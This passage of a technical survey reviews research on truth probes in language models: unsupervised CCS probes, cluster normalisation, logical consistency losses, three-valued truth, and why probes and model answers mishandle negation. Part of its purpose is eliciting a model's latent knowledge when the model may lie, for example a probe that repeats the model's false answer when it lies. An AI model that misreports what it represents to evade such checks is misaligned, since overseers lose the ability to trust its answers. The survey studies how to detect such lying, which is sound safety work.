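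Shah's explanation was that activations vary much more along basic features than along their combinations. Marks's plots support this. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth. Combinations may also arise as by-products. If *a* and *b* are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, then

*a* exclusive-or *b* = *a* + *b* − 2 (*a* and *b*).

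A model that stores "*a* and *b*" along its own direction therefore also makes the exclusive-or readable, without storing it separately. A model would have a reason to store the conjunction of "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan", but hardly any reason to store that of "Alice" and "not". Another reply proposed that features share parts of the network, so the presence of one feature slightly changes how the model represents another, and a probe can detect the change.

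Other replies suggest that there are fewer candidates than the counting argument implies. One commenter tried a different model with Amazon reviews and could read the exclusive-or with at most 75% accuracy. Another proved that activations need at least about 2^(*n*/2) numbers for every exclusive-or of *n* independent features to be linearly readable. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 numbers per activation, enough for at most 24 features. Marks and Shah came closer to agreeing on the practical question. Marks thought that features such as "true according to Alice" might be manageable but that arbitrary combinations would not, and Shah expected most arbitrary combinations to be too weak to matter. Shah still preferred to train probes with labels.

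### Removing distractions by clustering

Cluster normalisation removes many of these unwanted combinations before training. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each contrast pair, which cancels whatever takes opposite values in the two halves, including truth, and keeps what the halves share, such as the last word. They group similar averages into clusters, then normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset.

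To see why this helps, let the label be +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let the last word be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The distracting direction holds the product of the two. Among all texts labelled "positive", the product is +1 for half and −1 for the other half, so its average is 0 and ordinary normalisation leaves it unchanged. Within the "Banana" cluster, the product is +1 for every text labelled "positive", so subtracting the average of 1 reduces them all to 0 and removes the distraction. The truth signal remains because each label is right for about half of the reviews in the cluster.

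The table shows accuracy in per cent on Mistral-7B. CommonClaim appears with its plain prompt, without the instruction about myths.

| Task | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Reviews with random words | Principal component analysis | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
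| Reviews with Alice's opinion | Principal component analysis | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| CommonClaim | Principal component analysis | 66 | 66 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation produced large gains with random words, and Laurito and colleagues found similar improvements in five other models. Alice's opinion was a weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Most CCS probes on Mistral-7B fell to chance accuracy at classifying sentiment, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion. Cluster normalisation did not help with the wording of prompts, because there was no separate distraction to remove. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish what a model knows from what a simulated person would think.

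The method works only if the averages contain no information about the right answers, which Laurito and colleagues list as a possible limitation. Both halves of a pair share the review's sentiment, just as they share the last word. If the clusters separated favourable from unfavourable reviews, "positive" would be the true label throughout one cluster and the false label throughout the other. Normalisation would then remove the information about truth in the same way it removes the random words. Nothing in the procedure prevents this, and without labels an experimenter might not notice.

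### Whether more logic would help

CCS uses only negation, so a natural response is to require consistency with more logical rules. Hänni's team proposed a loss for every rule of inference. This would exclude probes that track random words. Suppose an experimenter adds questions that join two others with "and", and puts "Banana" or "Shed" at random after every question. A probe that reads the last word is consistent only if each conjunction ends in "Banana" exactly when both its parts do. The words are independent, so this holds for about half the conjunctions, and the rest produce a large loss. Farquhar and colleagues agree that methods using more logic could avoid such trivial distractions.

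But adding logical constraints does not narrow down the answers to simple questions. Ten logically unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. Each set fixes the truth value of every negation, conjunction and disjunction built from the ten, and the results obey all the rules of logic. Extra losses can therefore exclude only model features that behave irregularly across compound sentences, so a feature that assigns truth values coherently will not be excluded, even if the values are wrong.

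Other people's beliefs are likely candidates. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model trained on internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A simulated physician of the 1850s might believe that bad air causes cholera, that if it does then clearing away refuse prevents the disease, and that clearing away refuse does prevent it. Hänni's loss for this inference is min(1, 1, 1 − 1) = 0. A complete and careful record of the physician's opinions would also satisfy the other rules, like the alternative history in which Napoleon won at Waterloo. But a model would benefit more from representing the physician's opinions, because people wrote such opinions down.

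Logical losses could still exclude simulated people who contradict themselves, and known answers could exclude the physician, because we now know what causes cholera. Neither would exclude a coherent present-day expert whose mistakes nobody has yet discovered. This expert is the human simulator from the vault example, and it would agree with the truth on every question that people can check. We don't know how often models contain a complete record of such an expert's beliefs. The experiments with Alice involved one opinion at a time and did not test whether a probe could follow her beliefs through negations, conjunctions and inferences.

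### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to the assumption that every statement is either true or false. When a probe gives 0.5, the model may not know the answer, or the probe may need more training. The text may also have no truth value because it is a request or an unfinished sentence such as "Boston is in". A probe with only two classes cannot distinguish these cases.

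Allowing a third class also weakens the law behind CCS. Negation swaps true and false but leaves "neither" unchanged, so "not A" is true exactly when A is false. It follows that

P(A is true) + P(not A is true) = 1 − P(A is neither).

CCS assumes that the last term is zero. Without that assumption, the two probabilities can add up to anything from 0 to 1, so a probe that outputs 0 for every text satisfies the law, and the confidence loss does not penalise it. A more realistic logic therefore constrains a search without labels even less.

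Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train their probe with labels. It combines three linear classifiers, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two. Most truth probes read only the last token, but this one learns which tokens carry the signal, favouring those that complete the claim. It abstains when a statement's score differs too much from the scores of labelled statements set aside for calibration. The data cover city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions, in affirmative and negated form. The "neither" statements contain invented names that imitate the letter patterns of real ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

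They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored the probe by a correlation that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance, reduced in proportion to how often the probe abstains. The probe scored above 0.7 on all but one combination of model and subject. A difference-in-means probe, adapted to label unusual statements "neither", did much worse. On word definitions in Qwen-2.5-14B, it recognised only 7% of the "neither" statements. How well three-class probes transferred between subjects depended on the training data. Those trained on word definitions averaged 0.90 on cities, while those trained on cities averaged 0.63 on word definitions.

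The models did not always represent truth and falsehood as opposites. In models without chat training, the signals for the two were sometimes strongest at different depths. Shifting activations forward and backward along the "true" direction had opposite effects on the probability of the correct continuation for about 80% of statements, compared with 76% for the "false" direction. These averages leave out models in which the intervention failed altogether, including both versions of Gemma-2-9B.

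The third class less clearly represents the absence of a truth value. The classifier for "neither" often worked well in early layers, and sometimes responded to a name like "Staakess" before the sentence had made any claim. In one Llama model, statements about moniliasis, a real disease, lay close to the "neither" region. Both results suggest that the probe partly detects unfamiliar words. The negated examples may also have a truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate" as neither true nor false, but on Bertrand Russell's account of names it can be true, because no such city exists.

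Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, separated familiarity from truth by adding statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled one kind of statement that was neither true nor false as true and trained it again. Relabelling statements with invented names changed up to 40% of the probe's judgements about which statements were true, with the largest changes on word definitions. Relabelling the fictional statements changed at most 8.2%. The models seem to distinguish familiar fiction well from fact, but which statements a probe classifies as true can depend heavily on how people label statements about things the model has never encountered.

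## Do truth probes carry over to negated statements?

Probes trained on affirmative statements often classify negated ones backwards, and researchers disagree about why. *Truth is Universal* attributes this to the training data, because under its two-direction model, affirmative statements alone cannot separate truth from association. Alternatively, a weak model may not represent truth the same way in affirmative and negated statements, in which case no probe could be expected to work on both. Or experimenters may have taken activations from layers where the model had not yet finished processing "not".

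### Weaker and stronger models

Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency lies in the language model, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed it to the probing method. Bao's team used the six topics from *Truth is Universal*, training probes on the affirmative statements of one topic and testing them on negated versions of the same facts, so the test required no new knowledge. They tried four kinds of probe: logistic regression, difference in means, a small neural network, and a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

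The table shows on how many of the six topics the probes transferred, by their lenient standard of an AUROC above 0.5.

| Model | Layer used (base, tuned) | Base version | Chat or instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12, 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13, 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12, 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33, 33 | 5 | 6 |

Bao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B separately. Its probes transferred on four topics but hardly at all on general scientific facts, similar to the results for the models in the middle of the table.

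The threshold of 0.5 makes the middle rows hard to interpret. A probe that ranked negated statements at random would pass on about three topics out of six. If the topics were independent, it would pass on four or more about a third of the time (22 chances in 64). The first and last rows are more informative, because a random probe would have only a 1 in 64 chance of failing on all six topics, and the same chance of passing on all six.

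The table also mixes the effects of model generation and size, since the Llama 3.1 models are newer than the Llama 2 models that failed, and the largest are also bigger. According to a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, probes on LLaMA-2-70B often worked on negated statements about cities and Spanish words, even though the true statements in those sets tend to be improbable as text. Llama-2-7B belongs to the same generation, so size seems to matter even without newer training methods.

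From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, Bao and colleagues' choice among four probes made almost no difference. They take this as further evidence that the model matters more than the probe. But all four probes were trained on the same affirmative statements, in which truth and association coincide, and a support vector machine is no more likely than logistic regression to learn truth rather than association from them. The experiment is good evidence that the probe's design is not the cause, but it does not test whether the training data is.

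Some separate evidence suggests that Llama-2-7B lacked a strong direction shared by affirmative and negated statements. To choose a layer, Bao and colleagues compared the distance between the average true and average false activations with the spread within each group, using a mixture of affirmative, negated and compound statements. Association cancels out of the averages for the affirmative and negated statements, so a large distance suggests that the model separates true from false in the same way for both. Llama-2-7B had a clear peak only for Spanish translations and showed very little separation on the other five topics. A probe trained on both polarities would probably have had little signal to use on those five. On Spanish translations, it might have done better than the affirmative-only probes, which failed on that topic too.

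### The same model at different layers

Bao and colleagues took activations from one layer of each model, between a third and two fifths of the way through. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer. They also varied the prompt and the difficulty of the statements, using nine tasks that ranged from single facts about cities to counting and arithmetic. Their four models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion parameters. To test negation, they used 1,594 affirmative and 1,594 negated statements about cities. They trained each probe on 70% of the affirmative statements, using the activation at the final full stop, and tested it on negated statements at the same layer.

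In this experiment, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tended to label true negated statements false and false ones true in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well from the middle layers on. An experimenter who looked only at layer 8 would conclude that the probe had found association, while the same procedure on the same sentences at layer 25 would suggest a truth direction that affirmative and negated statements share.

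Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along the association direction *p* and the general direction *g*. If the two are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to |*p*|² and |*g*|², and they determine the angle between the direction that separates affirmative statements, *g* + *p*, and the one that separates negated statements, *g* − *p*:

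cosine = (|*g*|² − |*p*|²) / (|*g*|² + |*p*|²).

| Layer | Share along *p* | Share along *g* | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | (0.10 − 0.38) / 0.48 = −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |

By layer 16, the general direction had the larger share and the association direction was fading, so the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions would be positive. The two directions start out roughly opposed, become perpendicular, and then point in more similar directions. Marks and Tegmark had described the same sequence in plots of LLaMA-2-13B. They suggested that the model first computes something like close association and later a more abstract feature that matches truth in both sets. Clear structure also appeared at later layers for statements with more complicated logic.

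*Truth is Universal* analysed layer 12 of its Llama 3 model, where Poulis and colleagues measured the two shares as equal. They therefore interpret the two-direction picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. This is supported by the fact that probe directions differ between early layers but are much more alike between late ones. The algebra of the two directions can still describe every layer if the lengths of *g* and *p* are allowed to change, but the prediction now depends on the layer. A probe trained on affirmative statements should fail on negated statements in early layers and succeed in late ones, and in this model it does.

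The layer results also weaken the case that transfer fails because the models are not capable enough. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bao and colleagues used layer 13, close to the point where the two directions are equally strong, and a later layer might have given more than four successes. Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer among simple, negated and joined statements about cities in all four models they tested. The smallest, Gemma-2-2b-it, has 2.1 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Llama-2-7B-Chat, which failed on every topic. Parameter count therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though capability could still matter, since Gemma 2 is newer and may be better trained for its size.

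### Where looking later does not help

Even deep inside a model, truth probes can rank negated statements backwards, scoring false ones higher than true ones. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on simple city statements in the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, which had learned only to predict text. The prompt asked whether the statement was true or false, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. On negated statements, the probes' scores correspond to an AUROC of about 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus, where 0.5 is chance. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, the same procedure gave about 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 0.98 for Apertus.

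Probes trained on the negated statements themselves separated them perfectly at the same layer of both base models. Truth was therefore decodable for negated statements, but the probes trained on affirmative statements used the wrong direction. Laubrock did not train a probe on both polarities together, so there may have been a shared direction that neither probe learned. The base-model result limits what can be concluded from the layer-by-layer experiment, because all four models in that experiment were instruction-tuned. In base models, the inversion may disappear only after the middle layers, or never.

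Vicidomini fit a general direction to both affirmative and negated statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, and tested it at layer 14 of 28 on facts left out of training. The result is the clearest evidence that a probe's training data can cause it to misclassify negated statements. In the same model and layer, adding negated examples to the training data turned an almost complete inversion into nearly correct classification.

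If the calculation from the variance shares is roughly right, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passes −0.415 somewhere between layers 7 and 12, less than two fifths of the way through the model. In Qwen, the cosine was still −0.415 at the halfway point. Weaker models may complete the same processing later, or not at all, but one layer of one small model is weak evidence for this.

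Vicidomini chose layer 14 because affirmative statements separated well there. This common way of choosing a layer cannot detect the problem, because a probe that reads only association also does well on affirmative statements. There is also no standard depth to use instead, because the layer where affirmative truth was easiest to read varied across the study's 14 small models from six families. It ranged from about 36% of the way through Llama-3.2-3B to about 63% of the way through one of the Granite models. Vicidomini ran the negation test only on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it isn't known whether the other 13 models invert negated statements at these layers.

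### Asking whether a statement is correct

Most of these probes read activations from a bare statement, with nothing in the input that calls for judging whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues tested whether adding such a request makes a difference. They put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the activation at the final colon.

Adding the question changed the truth directions considerably. For simple, negated and joined statements about cities, the direction found with the question was almost perpendicular to the one found without it. Adding the question also made probes trained on bare statements much less accurate at certain layers, for both affirmative and negated statements. Different wordings of the question, such as asking for "TRUE or FALSE", produced similar directions.

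Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference.
- Leaving out "Answer" while keeping the question gave almost the same directions as bare statements.
- Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." while keeping "Answer:" also moved the directions, but less than a real question did.

So the question alone was not enough, and the cue to answer had some effect even without a question. One explanation is that the model is already computing its reply when it processes "Answer:", and the probe partly detects the upcoming "yes" or "no". Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so this remains a guess. If it is correct, it is a serious problem for elicitation, because a probe that detects the upcoming answer would give the same false answer as the model when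 the model lies.

The prompt affected which direction marks truth more than it affected whether affirmative and negated statements share that direction. In later layers, probes trained on affirmative statements still worked on negated ones with every version of the prompt. Adding a question to the prompt also improved transfer from arithmetic. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and joined statements about cities, and 1.0 when the prompts included a question. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly without the question but averaged 0.96 with it.

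This is some of the strongest evidence for a shared truth direction in that model. The sums contain neither the word "not" nor any information about which cities are in which countries, so a probe trained on them cannot have learned to associate cities with countries. The AUROC averaged 0.96 over three kinds of statement, so it was at least about 0.87 on the negated ones, even if it was perfect on the other two.

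### CCS on statements with opposite meanings

A CCS probe cannot succeed by detecting association alone, but one trained on pairs ending in "Yes" and "No" could still give inconsistent results for a statement and its opposite. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested this on 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters.

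The material consists of pairs of harmful and safe claims about social groups, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles" and "Women excel in leadership roles". Each claim appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", giving four texts per pair. One dataset has 625 pairs built around negation. The word "not" occurs in 53% of the harmful claims and 48% of the safe ones, so its presence barely helps to tell them apart. A second dataset mixes negations with claims that express the opposite view in other words.

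Besides accuracy, Sadiekh and colleagues used a contradiction index, which is high when the probe agrees with both claims or rejects both:

contradiction = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No).

Suppose a probe gives the safe claim 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful claim 0.11 with "Yes" and 0.89 with "No". The index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 = 0.17. A probe that gave 0.5 to all four texts would score 0.5. Polar consistency measures whether accepting the safe claim gets the same value as rejecting the harmful one. It is close to zero for a consistent probe, but also for one that gives 0.5 to every text, so it is informative only alongside accuracy.

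CCS did much better on models with at least 2 billion parameters, reaching 75% accuracy in 28% of their layers across the two datasets, compared with 1.6% of the smaller models' layers. This is consistent with weak models being part of the problem, but also with the choice of layer mattering, because CCS fell short of 75% in most of the larger models' layers too. Instruction-tuned versions were generally more accurate and less contradictory than base versions.

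Even in the larger models' accurate layers, the probes were far from coherent by this measure. The median contradiction index was 0.41, closer to the 0.5 of an indifferent probe than to the 0.17 in the example. Some of this incoherence may come from the scale of CCS outputs, which are poor measures of a model's confidence. A probe that gave every true statement 0.6 and every false one 0.4 would classify every pair correctly and still have an index of 0.48.

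Sadiekh and colleagues tested whether the probes responded to the meaning of "not" by replacing it with the meaningless string "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average and polar consistency by 0.27, compared with differences of only 0.07 and 0.03 between the negated and mixed datasets. Accuracy also fell. In the extended version of the paper, they also tried other replacements, including "moo", "432" and a row of slashes. These lowered accuracy in models that had separated the original claims reasonably well, but had no consistent effect in the others. In a version of DeBERTa fine-tuned to detect hate speech, replacing "not" with "ttt" hardly changed the pattern of scores, possibly because the model relied on other words in the sentences.

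The control shows that the larger models' probes depended on "not" and did not simply sort the claims by subject. It is weaker evidence that the probes tracked truth, because "not suited for leadership" is hostile as well as false, and a probe for hostility would also depend on "not". The replacement strings also make the sentences ungrammatical, which could disturb the activations. The experiment does not test whether a probe trained only on affirmative claims would transfer to negated ones, since CCS was trained on both.

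### A test that could separate the explanations

The three explanations are compatible, and each has a case that supports it best. Qwen2.5-1.5B supports the one based on training data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the one based on layers, and Llama-2-7B the one based on weak models, though less clearly, because Bao and colleagues tested only one layer. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary all three at once. This means taking several sizes of model from one family, in base and tuned versions, and training one probe on affirmative statements and another on an equal mixture of both polarities at every layer. The explanations predict different results on negated statements:

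| Main cause of failure | Probe trained on affirmative statements | Probe trained on both polarities |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fails even in strong models and late layers | Succeeds where the other probe fails |
| Weak model | Fails at every layer of weak models, succeeds in strong ones | Also fails in weak models |
| Layer | Fails in early layers and succeeds in later ones, in weak and strong models | Also fails in the early layers |

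The existing evidence on large models is incomplete. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the strongest model in these transfer experiments, dates from 2024, and Bao and colleagues tested it at only one layer with a threshold of 0.5. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general direction to both polarities at layer 49. This direction separated true from false statements perfectly within each polarity, and its AUROC on other held-out statements was between 0.94 and 1.00 across 15 models. Those models therefore have a direction that works for both polarities, but nobody reported whether fitting to affirmative statements alone would have found it.

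The test should also use more than one kind of negation. Inserting "not" into a fixed template is easy at scale, but a probe could learn how that one word shifts the activations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses more varied denials written by language models, such as "Water contains no hydrogen atoms". The test should begin by asking the models about the negated statements directly. Vicidomini recommends such a check before any study of a model's geometry, because if the model cannot do the task, the noise in its activations is easily mistaken for a complicated representation.

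If probes trained only on affirmative statements worked at most layers of the strongest current models, negation would no longer be a good reason to distrust them. If they still failed where probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements succeeded, adding negated examples would easily fix the problem with negation, but this approach would not work for properties that people cannot vary in the training data.

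## How models compute negation, and why their answers can ignore it

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not how the model computed it or whether the model's answer depends on it. Several studies from 2026 examined both questions for negation and found that models do process "not", in steps that experimenters can partly trace, but that their answers often don't reflect the result.

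### Suppression and construction

Language models can recall many facts by adding up separate clues. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" each independently make "Italy" more likely. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that "not" cannot work this way. It can precede almost any phrase, so by itself it favours no particular answer. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model has to combine "not" with "amphibian".

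Zhou and colleagues tested two hypotheses about how models compute negation. Under **suppression**, the model raises the scores of words for animals and then lowers the scores of those that name amphibians. Under **construction**, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which directly raises the scores of suitable words such as "mammal".

Their dataset has 162 questions about subjects such as animals, materials and countries, each in four phrasings, which makes 648 entries. Every entry has a negated prompt, an affirmative version, and one correct answer for each, such as "dog" and "frog". They traced the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both base models, and found these steps:

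1. In early layers, attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, copies information about "not" to the last token of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a linear classifier at that token could tell "not an amphibian" from "an amphibian" almost perfectly.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. In Llama, this happens mainly around layer 14 of 32.
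3. The same attention layers also suppress words related to the original phrase, but more weakly.
4. In later layers, the feed-forward blocks, which transform each token's activation separately, raise the scores of specific answers.

The first step only puts "not" and "amphibian" in the same place, much like storing polarity and association side by side. Evidence that the model then combines them comes from the middle layers. When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention at the end of the prompt in those layers, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply. They also checked which words the attention output would favour if passed directly to the model's final prediction step. It favoured "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia".

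To test this on the whole dataset, Zhou and colleagues had another language model examine the ten most favoured words at each of nine layers. It found at least one word related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples. Among the most suppressed words, it found one related to the original phrase in over 30%. They conclude that models use both mechanisms, with construction playing the larger part. However, finding one related word at any of nine layers is an easy test to pass, so the percentages don't show how reliably either mechanism works. The evidence for the last step is even weaker, because they inspected the features behind only about 20 examples by hand and found interpretable ones that favoured the right kind of answer in eight.

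GPT-2 Small, an earlier model with 12 layers, also seems to process negation mainly in its middle layers. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) studied the model using 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. When they copied activations from affirmative sentences into their negated versions, the largest effects came from a few attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) in layers 4 to 6. On a set of more natural sentences, disabling these heads had a tiny effect in the opposite direction. The study's failure rates are hard to interpret because they include every case where "not" makes the original continuation less likely, which it often should.

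### Sensitive to "not" but often wrong

The models process "not", but they often complete negated prompts wrongly, for example with "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy by whether the correct answer scored higher than the incorrect one, and sensitivity as the share of entries in which negation shifts the scores in the right direction. If "frog" scores 6 points higher than "dog" after the affirmative prompt and 1 point higher after the negated one, the model is sensitive to the negation, but its answer is still wrong.

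The last column of the table shows accuracy after they disabled late attention. They let each token attend only to itself and the marker at the start of the text from a chosen layer onwards. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
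| Qwen 3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The high sensitivity shows that negation consistently affects the scores, even though accuracy of about 50% could also result from guessing. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to "shortcut" attention heads in the middle and late layers, which favour words that often occur with the negated phrase. Across checkpoints of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts first fell steeply, then recovered and levelled off, which suggests that the shortcuts form early in pretraining.

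Disabling late attention improved every model by 8 to 21 percentage points. These gains are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they tested it on. Even with late attention disabled, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcuts in late attention are probably not the only problem. Sensitivity is also a lenient measure, since it counts any shift in the right direction, however small.

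Models can also ignore negation because the correction itself is too weak, as Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They asked eight models ordinary questions and negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Of the ordinary questions that a model answered correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem is not limited to small or old models. Open-weight models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.

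In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found that "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that favour the right kind of answer, such as cities. The word also activates neurons that favour particular candidates, such as Paris. These effects also occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. One head's attention to the tokens that identify the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Doubling the changes in the selected neurons corrected about 41% of the failures.

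The model favours much the same candidates whichever answer it needs to exclude. So a model that tends to say "Paris" will get "What is not the capital of Spain?" right but may get the same question about France wrong. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53% of cases when its usual alternative differed from the original answer, but in only 34% when they were the same. This behaviour is much less systematic than the construction Zhou and colleagues describe, although the tasks also differ. In their task, "amphibian" appears in the prompt, whereas here the model has to recall "Madrid" before excluding it.

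In both studies, models completed a sentence or answered a question, but did not have to judge whether a negated statement was true. A model could represent "not gas" well and still fail to compare it with the information it has stored about oxygen.

### Perfect probes and reversed answers

Laubrock compared probes with models' own judgements of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". He used 748 pairs of true and false statements and tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their fine-tuned versions. Each model's score for a statement was the log-odds of "True" against "False" as the next word after the prompt.

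Laubrock reports how well the scores separate true from false statements as d′ ("d prime"), a measure from the psychology of perception:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC),

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives about 1, and an AUROC of 0.24 gives about −1. A negative d′ means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. Since a perfect AUROC would make d′ infinite, Laubrock caps the AUROC at 1 − 1/(2 × 748), which limits d′ to 4.54.

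The table shows d′ for probes trained on negated statements and for the models' answers to the same statements.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not available | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
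| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not available | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not available | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |

The probes were perfect or nearly so in every model, but the answers of several base models were less accurate. The base version of OLMo 2 had an AUROC of about 0.71, and the base version of Apertus about 0.27. Both had judged simple affirmative statements almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge about the cities' locations doesn't explain these scores. Supervised fine-tuning made the answers of both models far more accurate. The Gemma 3 models improved similarly, but their base versions gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 18% to 32%, so their base scores are less reliable. The answers of the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 were already accurate, and fine-tuning made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

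The probes trained on simple affirmative statements ranked negated statements backwards in the base models (d′ was −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus) but not in the fine-tuned ones (0.69 and 3.05). Laubrock suggests that the base models' answers followed the association direction that these probes had found. This fits Apertus, whose answers were also reversed, better than OLMo 2, whose answers were weakly correct. Laubrock did not check whether the probes and the answers agreed on individual statements.

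### When the threshold is to blame

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a model can give the same answer every time and still have useful information in its output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and most of the others differed from a valid conclusion only in an added or removed negation. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was 50% accurate. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89. This difference mostly ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, but it always favored "YES". Moving the threshold for answering "YES" raised accuracy to 81%, and giving the model four worked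 examples had almost the same effect.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which the answers carry no information:

- **Miscalibrated:** the output scores rank statements well, but the threshold is in the wrong place.
- **Concealed:** a probe can read the verdict from the activations, but the output scores don't reflect it.
- **Undetected:** neither the probe nor the output scores separate true from false.

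Most of the gap in their experiment was due to miscalibration. The probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in a model with 8 billion parameters. They recommend comparing probes with output scores as well as with final answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) illustrates why. It reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B detected clinical hazards with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of them. These two figures measure different things, though the paper treats the difference as a gap between knowledge and action. A model that ranks cases very well will still miss most hazards if its threshold for a warning is too high.

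A misplaced threshold explains why the base models kept answering "False", but it doesn't explain their d′ values, which don't depend on a threshold. If the scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For OLMo 2, this is Φ(0.40), or about 66%. For Apertus, no threshold would beat giving the same answer every time, because true statements tend to score lower than false ones. Villuri and colleagues found a similar reversal. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, the AUROC of its scores fell to 0.03 with one order of the options.

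### Where fine-tuning repaired the answers

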